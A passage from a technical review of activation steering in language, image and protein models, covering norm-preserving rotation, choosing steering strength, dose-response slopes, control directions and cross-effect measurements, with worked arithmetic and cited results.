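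Norm-preserving steering changes the angle and keeps the length ("norm" is the mathematical term for length). Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, write one version of it as

h′ = r(γv + √(1 − γ²) u)

Here r is the length of h, v is the steering direction scaled to length 1, and u is a vector of length 1 along the part of h perpendicular to v. γ replaces α and is the cosine of the angle we want between h′ and v. Since v and u are perpendicular and the squares of their weights add to 1, h′ always has the same length as h.

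Rotating the activation 27 degrees toward v from a right angle corresponds to γ ≈ 0.45. The rotated activation has a component of about 36 along v and 72 along its original direction, whereas adding the vector of length 40 would have left the original component at 80. Rotation therefore removes some of the activation's original content as it adds the attribute.

The argument for rotation is that the attribute is encoded in the activation's angle. Aparin and Gaintseva trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven language models with 1–70 billion parameters. Probes trained on activations scaled to length 1 were about as accurate as probes trained on the original activations. Probes that received only the length did little better than chance.

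Keeping the activations' length fixed can still harm the generated text. Aparin and Gaintseva compared rotation with a version of addition that sets α separately for each token to reach the same γ, so the two methods produce the same angles and differ only in length. With strong steering, rotation gave much higher perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, than addition did. When they stretched the rotated activations by 20% at γ = 0.7, perplexity fell by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the target attributes stayed within about 2.5 percentage points.

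The proposed explanation is that when an activation's length is fixed, increasing its component along v shrinks its original component. At γ = 0.7, an activation of length 80 that started at right angles to v has its original component reduced from 80 to 57, and stretching the activation by 20% raises that component to 69. This arithmetic is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it.

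In another comparison, they added the same αv to every token and then shrank each activation back to its original length, which hardly changed the results. Length seems to matter when steering forces every token to the same steep angle, but much less when a single α lets the angles vary. All these experiments steered at one depth, three-quarters of the way through each model. On this evidence, there is little reason to switch from plain addition to rotation for fluency, but a modest increase in length is worth trying when rotating strongly.

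### Finding the usable range

The most direct way to find the usable range is to raise α until the text degenerates. Chalnev and colleagues did this in 2024 with nine topics, using GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the text was on topic and whether it was coherent. For a London direction built by their own method, the topic score rose with α to more than 0.9 out of 1. For weddings, it peaked at about 0.75 and then fell. A direction can also have no usable range. A London direction computed as a difference of means never made the model mention London, even at high values of α.

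*Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) automates the sweep over steering coefficients and runs it separately for each input, because some inputs can be steered more strongly than others before the output degrades. It rejects an output if the end of the text repeats the passage just before it, or if the text reaches the length limit with no sign of ending. A binary search finds a coefficient that passes. The program then raises the coefficient in small steps until an output fails, and returns to the last coefficient that passed.

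Sweeps are slow because the model has to generate new text for every coefficient. Checking for repetition isn't enough to catch damage early, because a model can stop answering the question while its sentences are still fluent. Choosing the coefficient that scores best on the test questions would inflate the result. *Playing Devil's Advocate* avoids this by tuning the coefficient α on half of its questions and testing on the other half.

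Another way to choose the strength is to allow a fixed rise in prediction loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. This takes less computation because the steered model only has to predict existing text, not generate new text. To build the dataset for their method, Chalnev and colleagues set α for each vector so that the loss rose by 0.5, which multiplies perplexity by e^0.5 ≈ 1.65. *LocUS* (2026) accepts any strength that at most doubles perplexity on Wikipedia passages, which corresponds to a rise in loss of at most 0.69.

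Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain how loss should depend on α. In a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, they prove that for small α

rise in loss ≈ ½Vα²

where V is a variance that measures how unevenly the direction favors some tokens over others. There is no term in α alone, because a perfectly trained model is already at its minimum loss and any small push, in either direction, makes it worse. Doubling α should quadruple the rise in loss, and a budget four times smaller should halve the permitted α. Their experiments on eleven language models showed the same curve near zero, although at large α the loss levels off and the formula no longer applies.

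A loss budget treats sensitive and insensitive directions alike, so it is good for comparing them. But it doesn't measure the effect on the target, so the difference-of-means direction for London would receive a coefficient like any other.

For images, the counterpart of a loss budget is a bound on perceptual distance. An edited image should differ visibly from the original, but not so much that it becomes a different picture. Ekin and Gandelsman's elastic range search uses such a bound.

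The easiest way to set the steering strength is to use a fraction of the typical activation length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tries relative strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. In *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), the strongest positive setting for Llama 3.1 moved an activation by less than 30% of its length. But a fraction that works for one direction may be far too strong for another, so this method is better for deciding which coefficients to try than for choosing among them.

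The methods work best together. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding the largest α that doesn't clearly degrade the text, then choosing the lower value that brings out the target most while keeping the rise in loss within a set limit. *Your LLM, Your Style* sets similar limits on repetition and unparseable answers, and chooses the layer and the range of coefficients together. Choosing them together seems right, because a layer with a strong effect at one coefficient is of little use if the text breaks down at a slightly higher one.

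### Elastic range search

Ekin and Gandelsman wanted a slider that a user could drag from no edit to a full edit, with each step changing the image by a similar amount. Equal steps in α don't guarantee this, because the image may hardly change over the first half of the range and then change abruptly. Their algorithm treats the coefficients as beads joined by springs, where the tension in each spring is the DreamSim distance between the images at its two ends:

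1. Estimate the largest coefficient from the prompts used to learn the direction, by taking the largest inner product between their embeddings and the direction before it is scaled to length 1.
2. Double this maximum and generate an image. If the image is still acceptably close to the original, keep the larger maximum and try again. In practice, three doublings were enough.
3. Place a few coefficients at equal intervals between 0 and the maximum, and generate an image at each.
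4. Measure the distance between each pair of neighboring images. If the largest gap exceeds a threshold, insert a new coefficient halfway across it and measure again.
5. Otherwise, move each interior coefficient toward the neighbor across the larger gap, which evens out the two gaps. The steps shrink over time, and no coefficient may pass its neighbor.
6. Stop when nothing moves appreciably or after a set number of rounds. Discard the coefficients whose images are too close to the unsteered image or too far from it.

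The smallest and largest coefficients that remain are the ends of the usable range. The search generates about 14 images and takes about 26 seconds. It must run again for each prompt, but the direction can be reused. Ekin and Gandelsman don't run it on video, for which they know of no good enough measure of perceptual distance.

DreamSim measures how much the image changed, regardless of what changed. If an age direction also turns women into men, the search will produce a slider that smoothly changes both age and gender. The search can also start the range at a coefficient where gender has visibly changed but age has not.

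To compare sliders, Ekin and Gandelsman introduced Monotonic Increment Deviation, or MID. They generate images at equally spaced coefficients and calculate, for each step, its share pᵢ of the total change in the target score and its share qᵢ of the total perceptual change:

MID = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Suppose a slider has two steps. The first makes 75% of the change in the smile and the second 25%, but each makes half of the perceptual change in the whole image. MID is then ½(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. A lower value is better, and 0 means that each step makes the same share of both changes.

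Ekin and Gandelsman compared their method with SAEdit and four other systems. FluxSpace alters the generator's internal activations without training, while Flux Slider, SliderEdit and Kontinuous Kontext train additional components. The edits included age, smiles, weather and cartoon style.

| Method | Image model | Edit success (ΔVQA, higher is better) | MID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FluxSpace | FLUX.dev | 0.15 | 0.33 |
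| SAEdit | FLUX.dev | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Flux Slider | FLUX.dev | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Ekin and Gandelsman, first token | FLUX.dev | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Ekin and Gandelsman, all tokens | FLUX.dev | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Ekin and Gandelsman, selected tokens | FLUX.dev | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Kontinuous Kontext | FLUX-Kontext | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| SliderEdit | FLUX-Kontext | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Ekin and Gandelsman, selected tokens | Qwen-Image-Edit | 0.63 | 0.42 |

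On FLUX.dev, adding a vector to selected tokens did about as well as Flux Slider, which requires training a component for each attribute. Comparisons across image models are less informative. The same steering method's score rose from 0.38 to 0.63 when applied to Qwen-Image-Edit, so some of SliderEdit's lead over the FLUX.dev methods may come from its image model.

MID means little without ΔVQA, because the three lowest MID values belong to methods that barely edit the image. MID also doesn't measure whether the steps are even. If the target and the image both changed only in the last step, p and q would be identical and MID would be 0, even though the slider would act like a switch. And despite the word "monotonic" in its name, MID ignores the sign of each change, so a smile that grows and then shrinks can score as well as one that grows steadily.

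### Past the end of the range

A face steered farther and farther from the gender boundary eventually stops looking like the same person, which Shen and colleagues called the distance effect. For the extreme case, they used the direction n itself as the generator's input. Once αn is much longer than the original vector, it largely determines the output, so every starting face approaches the same extreme example of the attribute.

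They also calculated how far a random input normally lies from the boundary. Each of the input's 512 entries is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Since n has length 1, the distance n·h follows the same distribution, whatever the number of entries. A random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of lying more than 5 units from the boundary, so a generator trained on such inputs has been trained on almost none beyond that distance.

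The limit applies to the face's final position along the direction, not to α. A face that starts at −2 can move by 7 before it reaches +5, while one that starts at +2 can move by only 3. Staying within 5 has not been proven to keep images good, since random inputs are already rare beyond 3. Measuring a step as a fraction of the input vector's length can mislead. A random input has a typical length of √512 ≈ 22.6, so a step of 5 is only 22% of its length, yet it can move the face outside almost all the inputs the generator was trained on.

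The bound holds for Z, where the inputs are normally distributed, but not for W. In Shen and colleagues' examples, the two spaces gave similar results near the boundary. Larger steps along the pose direction in Z also changed the person's skin color, while larger steps in W caused fewer unwanted changes.

Language models have a similar end point. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as α grows without limit, the steered model's predictions stop depending on the prompt. Transformers rescale the activation before turning it into predictions, so once αv is far larger than the original activation, only the direction of v matters. Before that point, most tokens related to the target become more likely, peak and then become less likely, while a few keep rising. At α = 200, the most likely next tokens for a direction toward joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", whatever the prompt.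 For some layers and concepts, the most likely token was a punctuation mark, and the model produced strings of dashes or periods. When Chalnev and colleagues steered with a London direction at well above its best coefficient, the model still wrote about London, but only about its fashion shows and art exhibitions.

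## Measuring the effect on the target across many outputs

In 2024, *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* criticized evaluations of steering for relying mainly on subjective demonstrations. It recommended quantitative measures, comparisons with baselines, and test inputs that resemble real use. In practice, this means running the model on many such inputs at several steering strengths and scoring every output.

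### The same inputs at several strengths

A paired design compares outputs generated from the same input at different steering coefficients. For every input, the researcher uses several coefficients across the usable range and keeps everything else the same, including the random seed.

Comparing each steered output with the unsteered output from the same input matters because outputs from different inputs often differ by more than steering changes them. Suppose, for example, that the apparent ages of generated faces have a standard deviation of 15 years and that steering adds 5 years on average. Comparing 20 steered faces with 20 other, unsteered faces gives a difference with a standard error of 15 × √(2/20) ≈ 4.7 years, almost as large as the effect. If the amount of aging has a standard deviation of 4 years, comparing the same 20 faces with and without steering reduces the standard error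 to 4/√20 ≈ 0.9 years.

Using the same seed keeps steered and unsteered pictures comparable, but it helps less with text, because one different word early in an answer can change everything after it. Researchers therefore sample several answers per prompt at each coefficient, or skip sampling and calculate the score from the model's probabilities.

A classifier, a judge (a language model that follows a written rubric) or a group of people can score the outputs. Classifiers need little compute and are consistent, but they exist only for some attributes. Judges can score almost anything that can be described in a rubric. People are slow, but they can check either kind of automatic scorer on a sample. The scorer should receive each output without the α that produced it. It also shouldn't be the probe that supplied the direction, because adding a probe's weight vector to an activation necessarily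 raises that probe's score, whether or not the output changes.

Two different scorers are better than one because disagreement between them is a useful warning that the outputs are no longer what the scorers were built for. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025, *Beyond Multiple Choice*) steered the sentiment of summaries and scored it with a word list and a neural classifier. Both scores rose steadily with the coefficient. When they steered readability and also asked for it in the prompt, their readability measures diverged at coefficients above 2, where the text had started to break down.

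### A slope for each input

The dose-response slope of an input is the change in its score per unit of α. The usual estimate is the slope of the least-squares line through that input's scores:

b = Σ (α − ᾱ) s(α) / Σ (α − ᾱ)²

s(α) is the score of the output generated at α, ᾱ is the average of the coefficients, and both sums run over all the outputs from that input. If a prompt's outputs score 2.0, 2.3, 2.5, 2.9 and 3.2 at α = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the numerator is 3.0 and the denominator is 10, so b = 0.30.

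With P inputs, the estimated effect is the average slope b̄. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the slopes divided by √P, and

t = b̄ / (standard deviation of the slopes / √P)

follows a t distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom if the true average is zero and the slopes are roughly normal. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, use this estimator with five coefficients, four samples at each and 96 prompts.

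Suppose four inputs have slopes of 0.30, 0.10, −0.05 and 0.25. The average is 0.15, the standard deviation is 0.158, and the standard error is 0.158/√4 = 0.079, so t is about 1.9. With three degrees of freedom, t would have to exceed 3.18 to be significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.10 to 0.40, so we can't tell from these four inputs whether the direction works. Seven inputs with the same average and standard deviation would give a significant result. More inputs would make the average more certain, but one input in four might still move backwards.

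P is the number of inputs, not the number of outputs. Ong and colleagues' design produces 1,920 outputs for each direction but leaves 95 degrees of freedom, because twenty answers to one prompt provide little information about other prompts. Prompts written from a single template are not fully independent either, so Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, resampled whole categories of questions to calculate a confidence interval.

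Whether the slope of −0.05 reflects a real backward movement depends on how much scores vary when only the seed changes. If this noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and each coefficient has one output, a single slope has a standard error of 0.5/√10 ≈ 0.158. The standard deviation of the four slopes is also 0.158, so noise alone could explain all the variation between them. Four seeds per coefficient would halve the standard error. Studies of generated text need repeated samples to distinguish an input that resists steering from one that had an unlucky draw.

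A slope is also a good summary only if the score changes roughly linearly with the coefficient. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steering toward toxicity did almost nothing until the coefficient reached about 2, probably because safety training suppressed toxic text. The topic score rose until the coefficient reached 2, but had fallen by the time it reached 5, as the text degraded. A single slope over the whole range would not describe either curve, so plotting the average score at each coefficient first helps show whether a line fits.

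### Averages, thresholds and individual responses

The average slope describes a mean shift. Someone who deploys a steered model may care more about how many outputs cross a threshold, such as how many answers change from agreeing to refusing. The same mean shift can produce many crossings or few, depending on how close each input's score was to the threshold before steering.

In multiple-choice tests of language models, the target's score is often a logit difference, which is the logit of the answer that shows the target behavior minus the logit of the other answer. A logit is the raw score from which a model computes a token's probability. If only two answers are possible, a logit difference of −3 gives the target answer a 5% chance, and −1 gives it a 27% chance. Steering that raises the difference from −3 to −1 makes the target answer more than five times as likely, but the model still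 prefers the other answer. If the difference starts at −0.5, a gain of 1 is enough to make the model prefer the target answer.

An output that already has the top score can't score any higher, so when most of the inputs show the attribute before steering, the slope will be small even if the direction is good.

Steering can change the spread of the outputs as well as their average. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, the smallest Llama model wrote news summaries with an average sentiment of −0.08 without steering, 0.20 at a coefficient of 1 and 0.79 at a coefficient of 2. The spread of individual scores was about 0.5 without steering and at a coefficient of 1, but only 0.1 at a coefficient of 2. If the scores were normally distributed, about 44% of the summaries would have been positive without steering, about 66% at a coefficient of 1 and nearly all at a coefficient of 2.

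When the steering coefficient rose from 1 to 2, average readability barely changed (4.94 to 5.40), but the spread doubled from 2.8 to 5.7. Stronger steering made the reading level of any one summary much less predictable.

These are spreads of *scores*, which can be quite different from the spread of *responses*, meaning how much each summary's score changed. The average sentiment score rose by 0.28 at a coefficient of 1. Every summary's score might have risen by 0.28, or two-thirds might have risen by 0.60 while a third fell by 0.36. The second pattern has appeared repeatedly in tests of language models.

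### Inputs that move against the direction

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to study this variation closely, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They learned difference-of-means directions for 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about the opinions and personality of an AI assistant. They then steered Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 chat models at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the logit differences.

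Tan and colleagues call inputs with negative slopes anti-steerable, and every dataset contained some. In datasets where steering worked well, the slopes formed a single wide cluster around the median. Where it worked badly, the slopes more often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero. In many of these datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable.

Some of the variation came from the format of the questions. For each question, Tan and colleagues randomly labelled the target answer "A" or "B", so the direction should not have encoded either letter. Even so, steering worked better on one dataset about corrigibility when the target answer was "B", and on one about self-awareness when it was "A". A similar bias affected answers of "Yes" and "No".

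Suppose the slope is 0.8 whenever the target answer is "A" and −0.4 whenever it is "B", and the two letters are equally common. The average is 0.2, so the direction seems to work weakly, but it actually pushes the model toward "A". Balancing the letters hides this bias without removing it, but averaging the slopes separately for each letter reveals it. In many datasets, though, Tan and colleagues found that most of the variation remained unexplained after they accounted for letters and words.

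In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with 36 similar datasets and the same Llama model. They learned directions from seven types of prompt and tested each direction on 500 questions per dataset. Directions from all seven types shifted the average logit difference the right way. But the logit difference shifted the wrong way on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst.

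A useless direction would move about half of all questions backwards by chance, so the 50% dataset shows no sign of steering on this measure, while steering on the 3% dataset is close to reliable. The count treats even a tiny decrease as a failure, and the model would still have given the same answer to many of these questions. But Braun and colleagues read logits directly instead of sampling text, so random variation in sampling can't explain the result.

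The coefficient could be part of the problem, since one α may suit some inputs and not others. Becker, Chu and Lao (2026), in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, choose a coefficient for each prompt and report that the logit difference improved on more than 77% of prompts. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they choose the coefficient by trying several and comparing the resulting logit differences, which is the same measure they use to evaluate the outcome. Even with coefficients chosen this way, up to 23% of prompts did not improve.

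The effect of steering also depends on the model. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, whereas the original studies had used a handful. Many models showed no improvement and some got worse. An average slope from one model therefore describes only that model, and it should be reported with the share of inputs for which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

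### A better score for the wrong reason

A target score can improve even when the target attribute hasn't. In 2025, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered language models away from social stereotypes (*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*). Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs as intended in pretrained models, which have learned only to predict text, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. Aggregate metrics did not show this difference.

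Suppose a model completes 100 sentences, 40 with a stereotype, 40 with its opposite and 20 with something irrelevant, and the bias score leaves out the irrelevant ones. Steering then turns all 20 irrelevant completions into anti-stereotyped ones. The share of stereotypes among the relevant completions falls from 50% to 40%, which looks like less bias, but the model still produces 40 stereotypes. Counting the outputs in every category, including those the score leaves out, would reveal this.

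Raedler and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning compresses activations into fewer directions, which would entangle stereotypes with unrelated behavior. Even if this hypothesis is wrong, a steering result from a pretrained model may not hold for the chat model built from it.

A score can also improve because the model stops answering. *Beyond Bias Scores* demonstrates this on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias. Each BBQ question offers two people from different social groups and an "unknown" option. In the ambiguous version the text doesn't settle the matter, so "unknown" is correct. In the other version, the text identifies one of the people as the answer. The score for ambiguous questions is a product:

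bias score = (share of questions answered with a person) × (2q − 1)

where q is the share of those answers that fit the stereotype. A model that always chooses "unknown" scores a perfect 0, whatever it would have said if pressed.

Li and colleagues steered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model along a difference-of-means direction for stereotypes and tested it on 28,824 questions in 11 categories. The score for ambiguous questions fell in all 11 categories. The score for questions with a determined answer, which ignores "unknown" responses, fell in only eight, and its average fall was one-seventh as large.

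The clearest case is religion, where the ambiguous score improved slightly, from 0.075 to 0.072, but the share of cases in which the model named a person fell from 84.5% to 48.5%. Dividing each score by the corresponding share gives 2q − 1, which rose from about 0.09 to 0.15, so the answers that still named a person had become more stereotyped.

In a test on six categories, steering changed the answer to "unknown" on 23.1% of ambiguous questions and on 20.8% of questions that had a definite answer. If steering had made the model more careful, the model would have switched to "unknown" mainly where that was right. Instructing the model to abstain, without steering, also reduced stereotyped answers to questions about age, from 52% to 32%.

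A falling score can also mislead when it is below zero, the unbiased value. For questions that combine race and social class, the score on determined answers fell from −0.005 to −0.072. BBQ's convention treats lower scores as better, but this one moved further from zero.

The Qwen setting was deliberately harsh, raising perplexity from 11.6 to 57.4. Across 99 combinations of model and settings, the answer rate accounted for more than half of the change in only 17%, and the median share was 4%. In a small Llama model, the ambiguous score didn't fall in any of six categories, while the score on determined answers fell in all six. Steering worked best in this model but would have looked useless judged by the ambiguous score alone. These outcomes can't be predicted from the description of the method, so the answer rate has to be measured for each model.

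### Control directions

Even if the average slope is clearly positive and the score measures the right thing, the effect may have nothing to do with the meaning of v. To check this, the researcher adds a control direction, which has the same length as v but lacks its meaning, at the same place and with the same coefficients.

The simplest control is a random vector of the same size as v, which tests whether any disturbance of that size would change the score. Ong and colleagues found that random directions moved their judge's scores by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale. One random vector could be unusual, so several are better. If v were just another random vector, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of having a larger effect than all 19 others.

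However, a steering vector could outperform a random vector without representing the target. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random vector and any given direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Random vectors are therefore nearly orthogonal to the few dozen directions that Shafran and Geva found a model's output is most sensitive to. A steering vector could have a larger effect just by aligning more closely with those directions.

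Shuffling the labels provides a tougher control. The researcher keeps the training examples, randomly reassigns their labels and fits a new direction with the same method. Any effect that remains must come from the method or the data, since the labels no longer mean anything. With difference of means, the new direction is the gap between the averages of two random groups. If each group has n examples and C is the covariance matrix of the activations, the gap has covariance 2C/n, so it tends to point where the activations vary most. This makes it a more realistic comparison than a random vector, provided the researcher rescales it to the length of v.

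When the real and shuffled directions come from a classifier, they can have the same weakness as the least-squares probe for birth years, and both may have little effect on the output. The real direction therefore needs to outperform both the unsteered model and the shuffled control.

In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) required a direction to pass all three comparisons. Their models read short stories about accidents and misdeeds and rated each person's responsibility or blame as "no", "low", "medium" or "high". Yu and colleagues trained probes for five attributes that psychologists consider relevant, such as whether the person acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent the harm. They then added or subtracted each probe's direction when the model chose its rating.

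Yu and colleagues compared each steered rating with the unsteered rating, the rating under a random direction and the rating under a direction from a shuffled-label probe. Both control directions used the same layer, token position, strength, sign and length as the real one. Adding the real direction had to give a higher rating than all three comparisons, and subtracting it had to give a lower one. An original rating of "no" could only increase, so they tested only addition, and for "high" they tested only subtraction. Other ratings had to pass both tests. A tie counted as a failure.

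A setting passed if significantly more than half of its questions succeeded against each of the three comparisons, at p < 0.01. With 100 questions, this required at least 63 successes. Yu and colleagues tested 50 combinations of model, attribute and type of rating. When they steered 60% of the way through the model, 33 combinations passed, compared with six at 20% and nine at the final layer. Intention and obligation passed in all five models, for both responsibility and blame, at 60% and 80% depth.

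This test is demanding because a direction that does nothing would produce only ties and score zero. It counts the questions on which the direction works rather than averaging the size of the effect, so a direction with a large effect on only a minority of questions would fail. A direction can still pass if it has no effect or the wrong effect on more than a third of the questions.

Control directions can't show whether a score improved for the right reason. On BBQ's questions about age, steering reduced the share of questions that got a stereotyped answer from 50.9% to 43.0%, while a random direction of the same length left it unchanged to three decimal places. This comparison shows that the learned direction caused the drop. But the share fell because the model answered only about 78% of the questions, down from about 99%. Among the questions it did answer, the stereotyped share rose from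 51.5% to 55.2%.

### Reversing the sign

Subtracting v should move the target attribute the other way. Damage to the output often moves a score the same way for both signs, as when garbled text of any kind seems less friendly to a judge. Comparing the two signs separates the effects:

directional part = [s(α) − s(−α)] / 2

common part = [s(α) + s(−α)] / 2 − s(0)

Suppose the unsteered score is 2.0, and it becomes 2.8 at α = 1 and 2.4 at α = −1. The directional part is 0.2 and the common part is 0.6. A study that tested only α = 1 would report a gain of 0.8, three-quarters of which does not depend on the sign of v. Including negative coefficients helps because the common part cancels out of the least-squares slope when the coefficients are symmetric around zero.

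For some interventions, reversing the direction's sign can't serve as a control. Li and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the activation's component along v, using the formula h′ = h − α(h·v)v. Replacing v with −v leaves h′ unchanged, so their study depends on other controls.

### The whole pipeline at α = 0

Adding zero times a vector changes nothing, so running a language model with α = 0 mostly checks for programming errors. In *Beyond Bias Scores*, this control produced no change to three decimal places. The control is essential when steering involves other processing, such as rebuilding an activation or resampling part of the output, because those steps can shift the score on their own.

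A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict the amino acids hidden from it. In *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, Hinjos and Urcelay (2026) steered such a model over 30 rounds. In each round, they hid a random 10% of the chain, added the steering direction to the activations at those positions, and had the model predict the hidden amino acids. In half of their runs, they also used a second network to add noise to each steered activation and then remove it, to bring the activation back to something typical of real proteins.

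They ran all of this at α = 0, starting from proteins with low and high values of each property:

| Property | No correction, low start | No correction, high start | With correction, low start | With correction, high start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrophobicity | +0.35 | −0.28 | +1.15 | +0.54 |
| Charge per amino acid | +0.06 | −0.04 | +0.06 | −0.07 |
| Instability | +15.0 | −15.5 | +4.7 | −27.1 |

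Without the correction, low hydrophobicity (the tendency to avoid water) rose and high hydrophobicity fell, because repeated resampling pulled every protein toward an ordinary composition. With the correction, hydrophobicity rose by 1.15 from the low starting point and 0.54 from the high one, without any steering. The larger shift was 2.5 times the standard deviation across the reference proteins (0.456). Subtracting the uncorrected changes leaves 0.80 and 0.82, so the correction added almost the same amount from both starting points. Anyone comparing corrected, steered proteins with the original ones would have attributed this increase to the steering direction.

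Hinjos and Urcelay therefore measured the effect of steering up minus the effect of steering down, which cancels any bias that is the same in both. But their upward runs started from proteins with low values and their downward runs from proteins with high values, so the pull toward ordinary composition doesn't cancel. At α = 0, up minus down is already 0.35 + 0.28 = 0.63 without the correction and 1.15 − 0.54 = 0.61 with it. Subtracting each run's own change at α = 0 removes both the shared bias and this pull.

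The effect attributed to steering is still large. At α = 0.128, the difference in hydrophobicity between steering up and steering down was 0.97 with the correction and 0.11 without it, and only the first was statistically significant. The correction shifted hydrophobicity by itself and also made the direction work better.

The pipeline can change a protein even when the drift is near zero. The correction replaced charged amino acids with others, chiefly leucine and valine, but net charge barely changed because the shares of positive and negative amino acids fell by nearly equal amounts, 4.0 and 4.4 percentage points.

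## Measuring changes in attributes that were not targeted

Researchers can measure side effects using the same outputs they used to test whether the target attribute changed. They score those outputs for other attributes and estimate a slope for each one, as they did for the target. The harder parts are choosing which attributes to score and deciding what to conclude when a score hardly changes.

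### The cross-effect matrix

The results form a table called the cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steering direction and a column for each measured attribute. The entry Mᵢⱼ is the change in attribute j when the researcher adds the direction for attribute i. The diagonal entries are the intended effects, and the others are cross-effects.

Shen and colleagues published an early matrix of this kind in 2020. They steered 2,000 generated faces along each of their five directions and compared the scores for all five attributes before and after. In PGGAN, the directions for age, gender and eyeglasses had these effects, where positive numbers mean older, more male or more likely to be wearing eyeglasses:

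| Direction added | Change in age | Change in gender | Change in eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Gender | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

Dividing a row by its diagonal entry gives the side effect per unit of intended change. The age direction changes gender 0.35/0.50 = 0.7 times as much as it changes age, and the eyeglasses direction changes gender about 1.5 times as much as it changes eyeglasses. Lowering α wouldn't reduce these ratios much if both scores respond roughly linearly, because both changes would shrink together.

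In StyleGAN's W space, the age direction raises the age score by 0.54 and changes the gender score by 0.03 and the eyeglasses score by 0.20. The ratio of side effect to age effect is about 0.06 for gender and 0.37 for eyeglasses, so the direction would seem almost perfectly selective if only gender were measured. StyleGAN is a better generator than PGGAN and has a much smaller side effect on gender, but its ratio for eyeglasses is higher than PGGAN's 0.16.

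The matrix isn't symmetric. In PGGAN, the age direction changes eyeglasses by 0.08, while the eyeglasses direction changes age by 0.19. Some of this is only a matter of scale. In the model of flat boundaries, a step of α along direction nᵢ changes attribute j by

λⱼα(nᵢ·nⱼ)

The inner product of two directions doesn't depend on their order, but λⱼ, which measures how quickly attribute j's score responds, depends on which attribute is measured. The diagonal entries estimate λα, because a vector of length 1 has an inner product of 1 with itself. They are 0.50 for age and 0.24 for eyeglasses. If α were the same for every direction, the eyeglasses direction should change age about 2.1 times as much as the age direction changes eyeglasses. The measured ratio is 2.4. For gender and eyeglasses, the same calculation gives 2.5, but the measured ratio is 4.6, so differences in scale don't fully explain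 the asymmetry.

The model also predicts that both entries in a pair have the same sign, because λ is always positive. This prediction often fails for language models, as a larger matrix below shows.

### Attribute Dependency

Comparing the side effects of two steering methods is harder than comparing entries in one row. A change of 0.2 may be large for one attribute and trivial for another, and a method that barely changes the target will usually have small side effects too. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, proposed a measure called Attribute Dependency that deals with both problems. It has two versions:

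mean-AD = E[ (1/k) Σ |Δlᵢ| / σ(lᵢ) ]

max-AD = E[ max |Δlᵢ| / σ(lᵢ) ]

Here lᵢ is the logit that a classifier gives to attribute i, and Δlᵢ is how much that logit changes after steering. σ(lᵢ) is the standard deviation of the logit over a large set of generated images. The sum and the maximum run over the k off-target attributes, and E is the average over images. The paper prints both formulas without absolute-value bars, although it describes the measure as the degree of change in other attributes. Without the bars, a rise in one attribute would cancel a fall in another.

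Suppose steering toward gray hair makes a face look 0.6 standard deviations older and 0.3 standard deviations more male, but doesn't change the smile. Over these three attributes, mean-AD is 0.3 and max-AD is 0.6. If we add 27 more attributes that don't change, max-AD stays at 0.6 but mean-AD falls to 0.03. Mean-AD values are therefore comparable only when they are computed over the same attributes, and max-AD is the better guide when a single large side effect would be a problem.

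To compare methods at equal strength, Wu and colleagues chose α separately for each image so that every method changed the target's logit by the same amount. They repeated this for several amounts, from a quarter of a standard deviation to one standard deviation, and scored all the methods on the same 3,000 images. They used logits instead of probabilities because a probability near 0 or 1 hardly changes even when the image visibly does. For example, images of a woman with light and heavy lipstick can get nearly the same probability but clearly different logits.

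The average absolute change is above zero even if steering does nothing, because classifiers react to irrelevant details. Wu and colleagues measured this baseline with a control group in which they left the steered vector unchanged and varied only the random noise the generator uses for fine texture. This noise slightly alters hair, skin and background. Only the part of a method's score above the baseline is evidence of a side effect.

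Wu and colleagues developed the measure to test steering at a new point in the model. StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN, converts each W vector into 9,088 numbers that control individual channels in its layers. Changing a single well-chosen number produced a lower mean-AD than either Shen and colleagues' method or GANSpace, which finds directions with principal component analysis. This was true for gender, gray hair and lipstick at every strength they compared.

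### Classifiers that share the generator's biases

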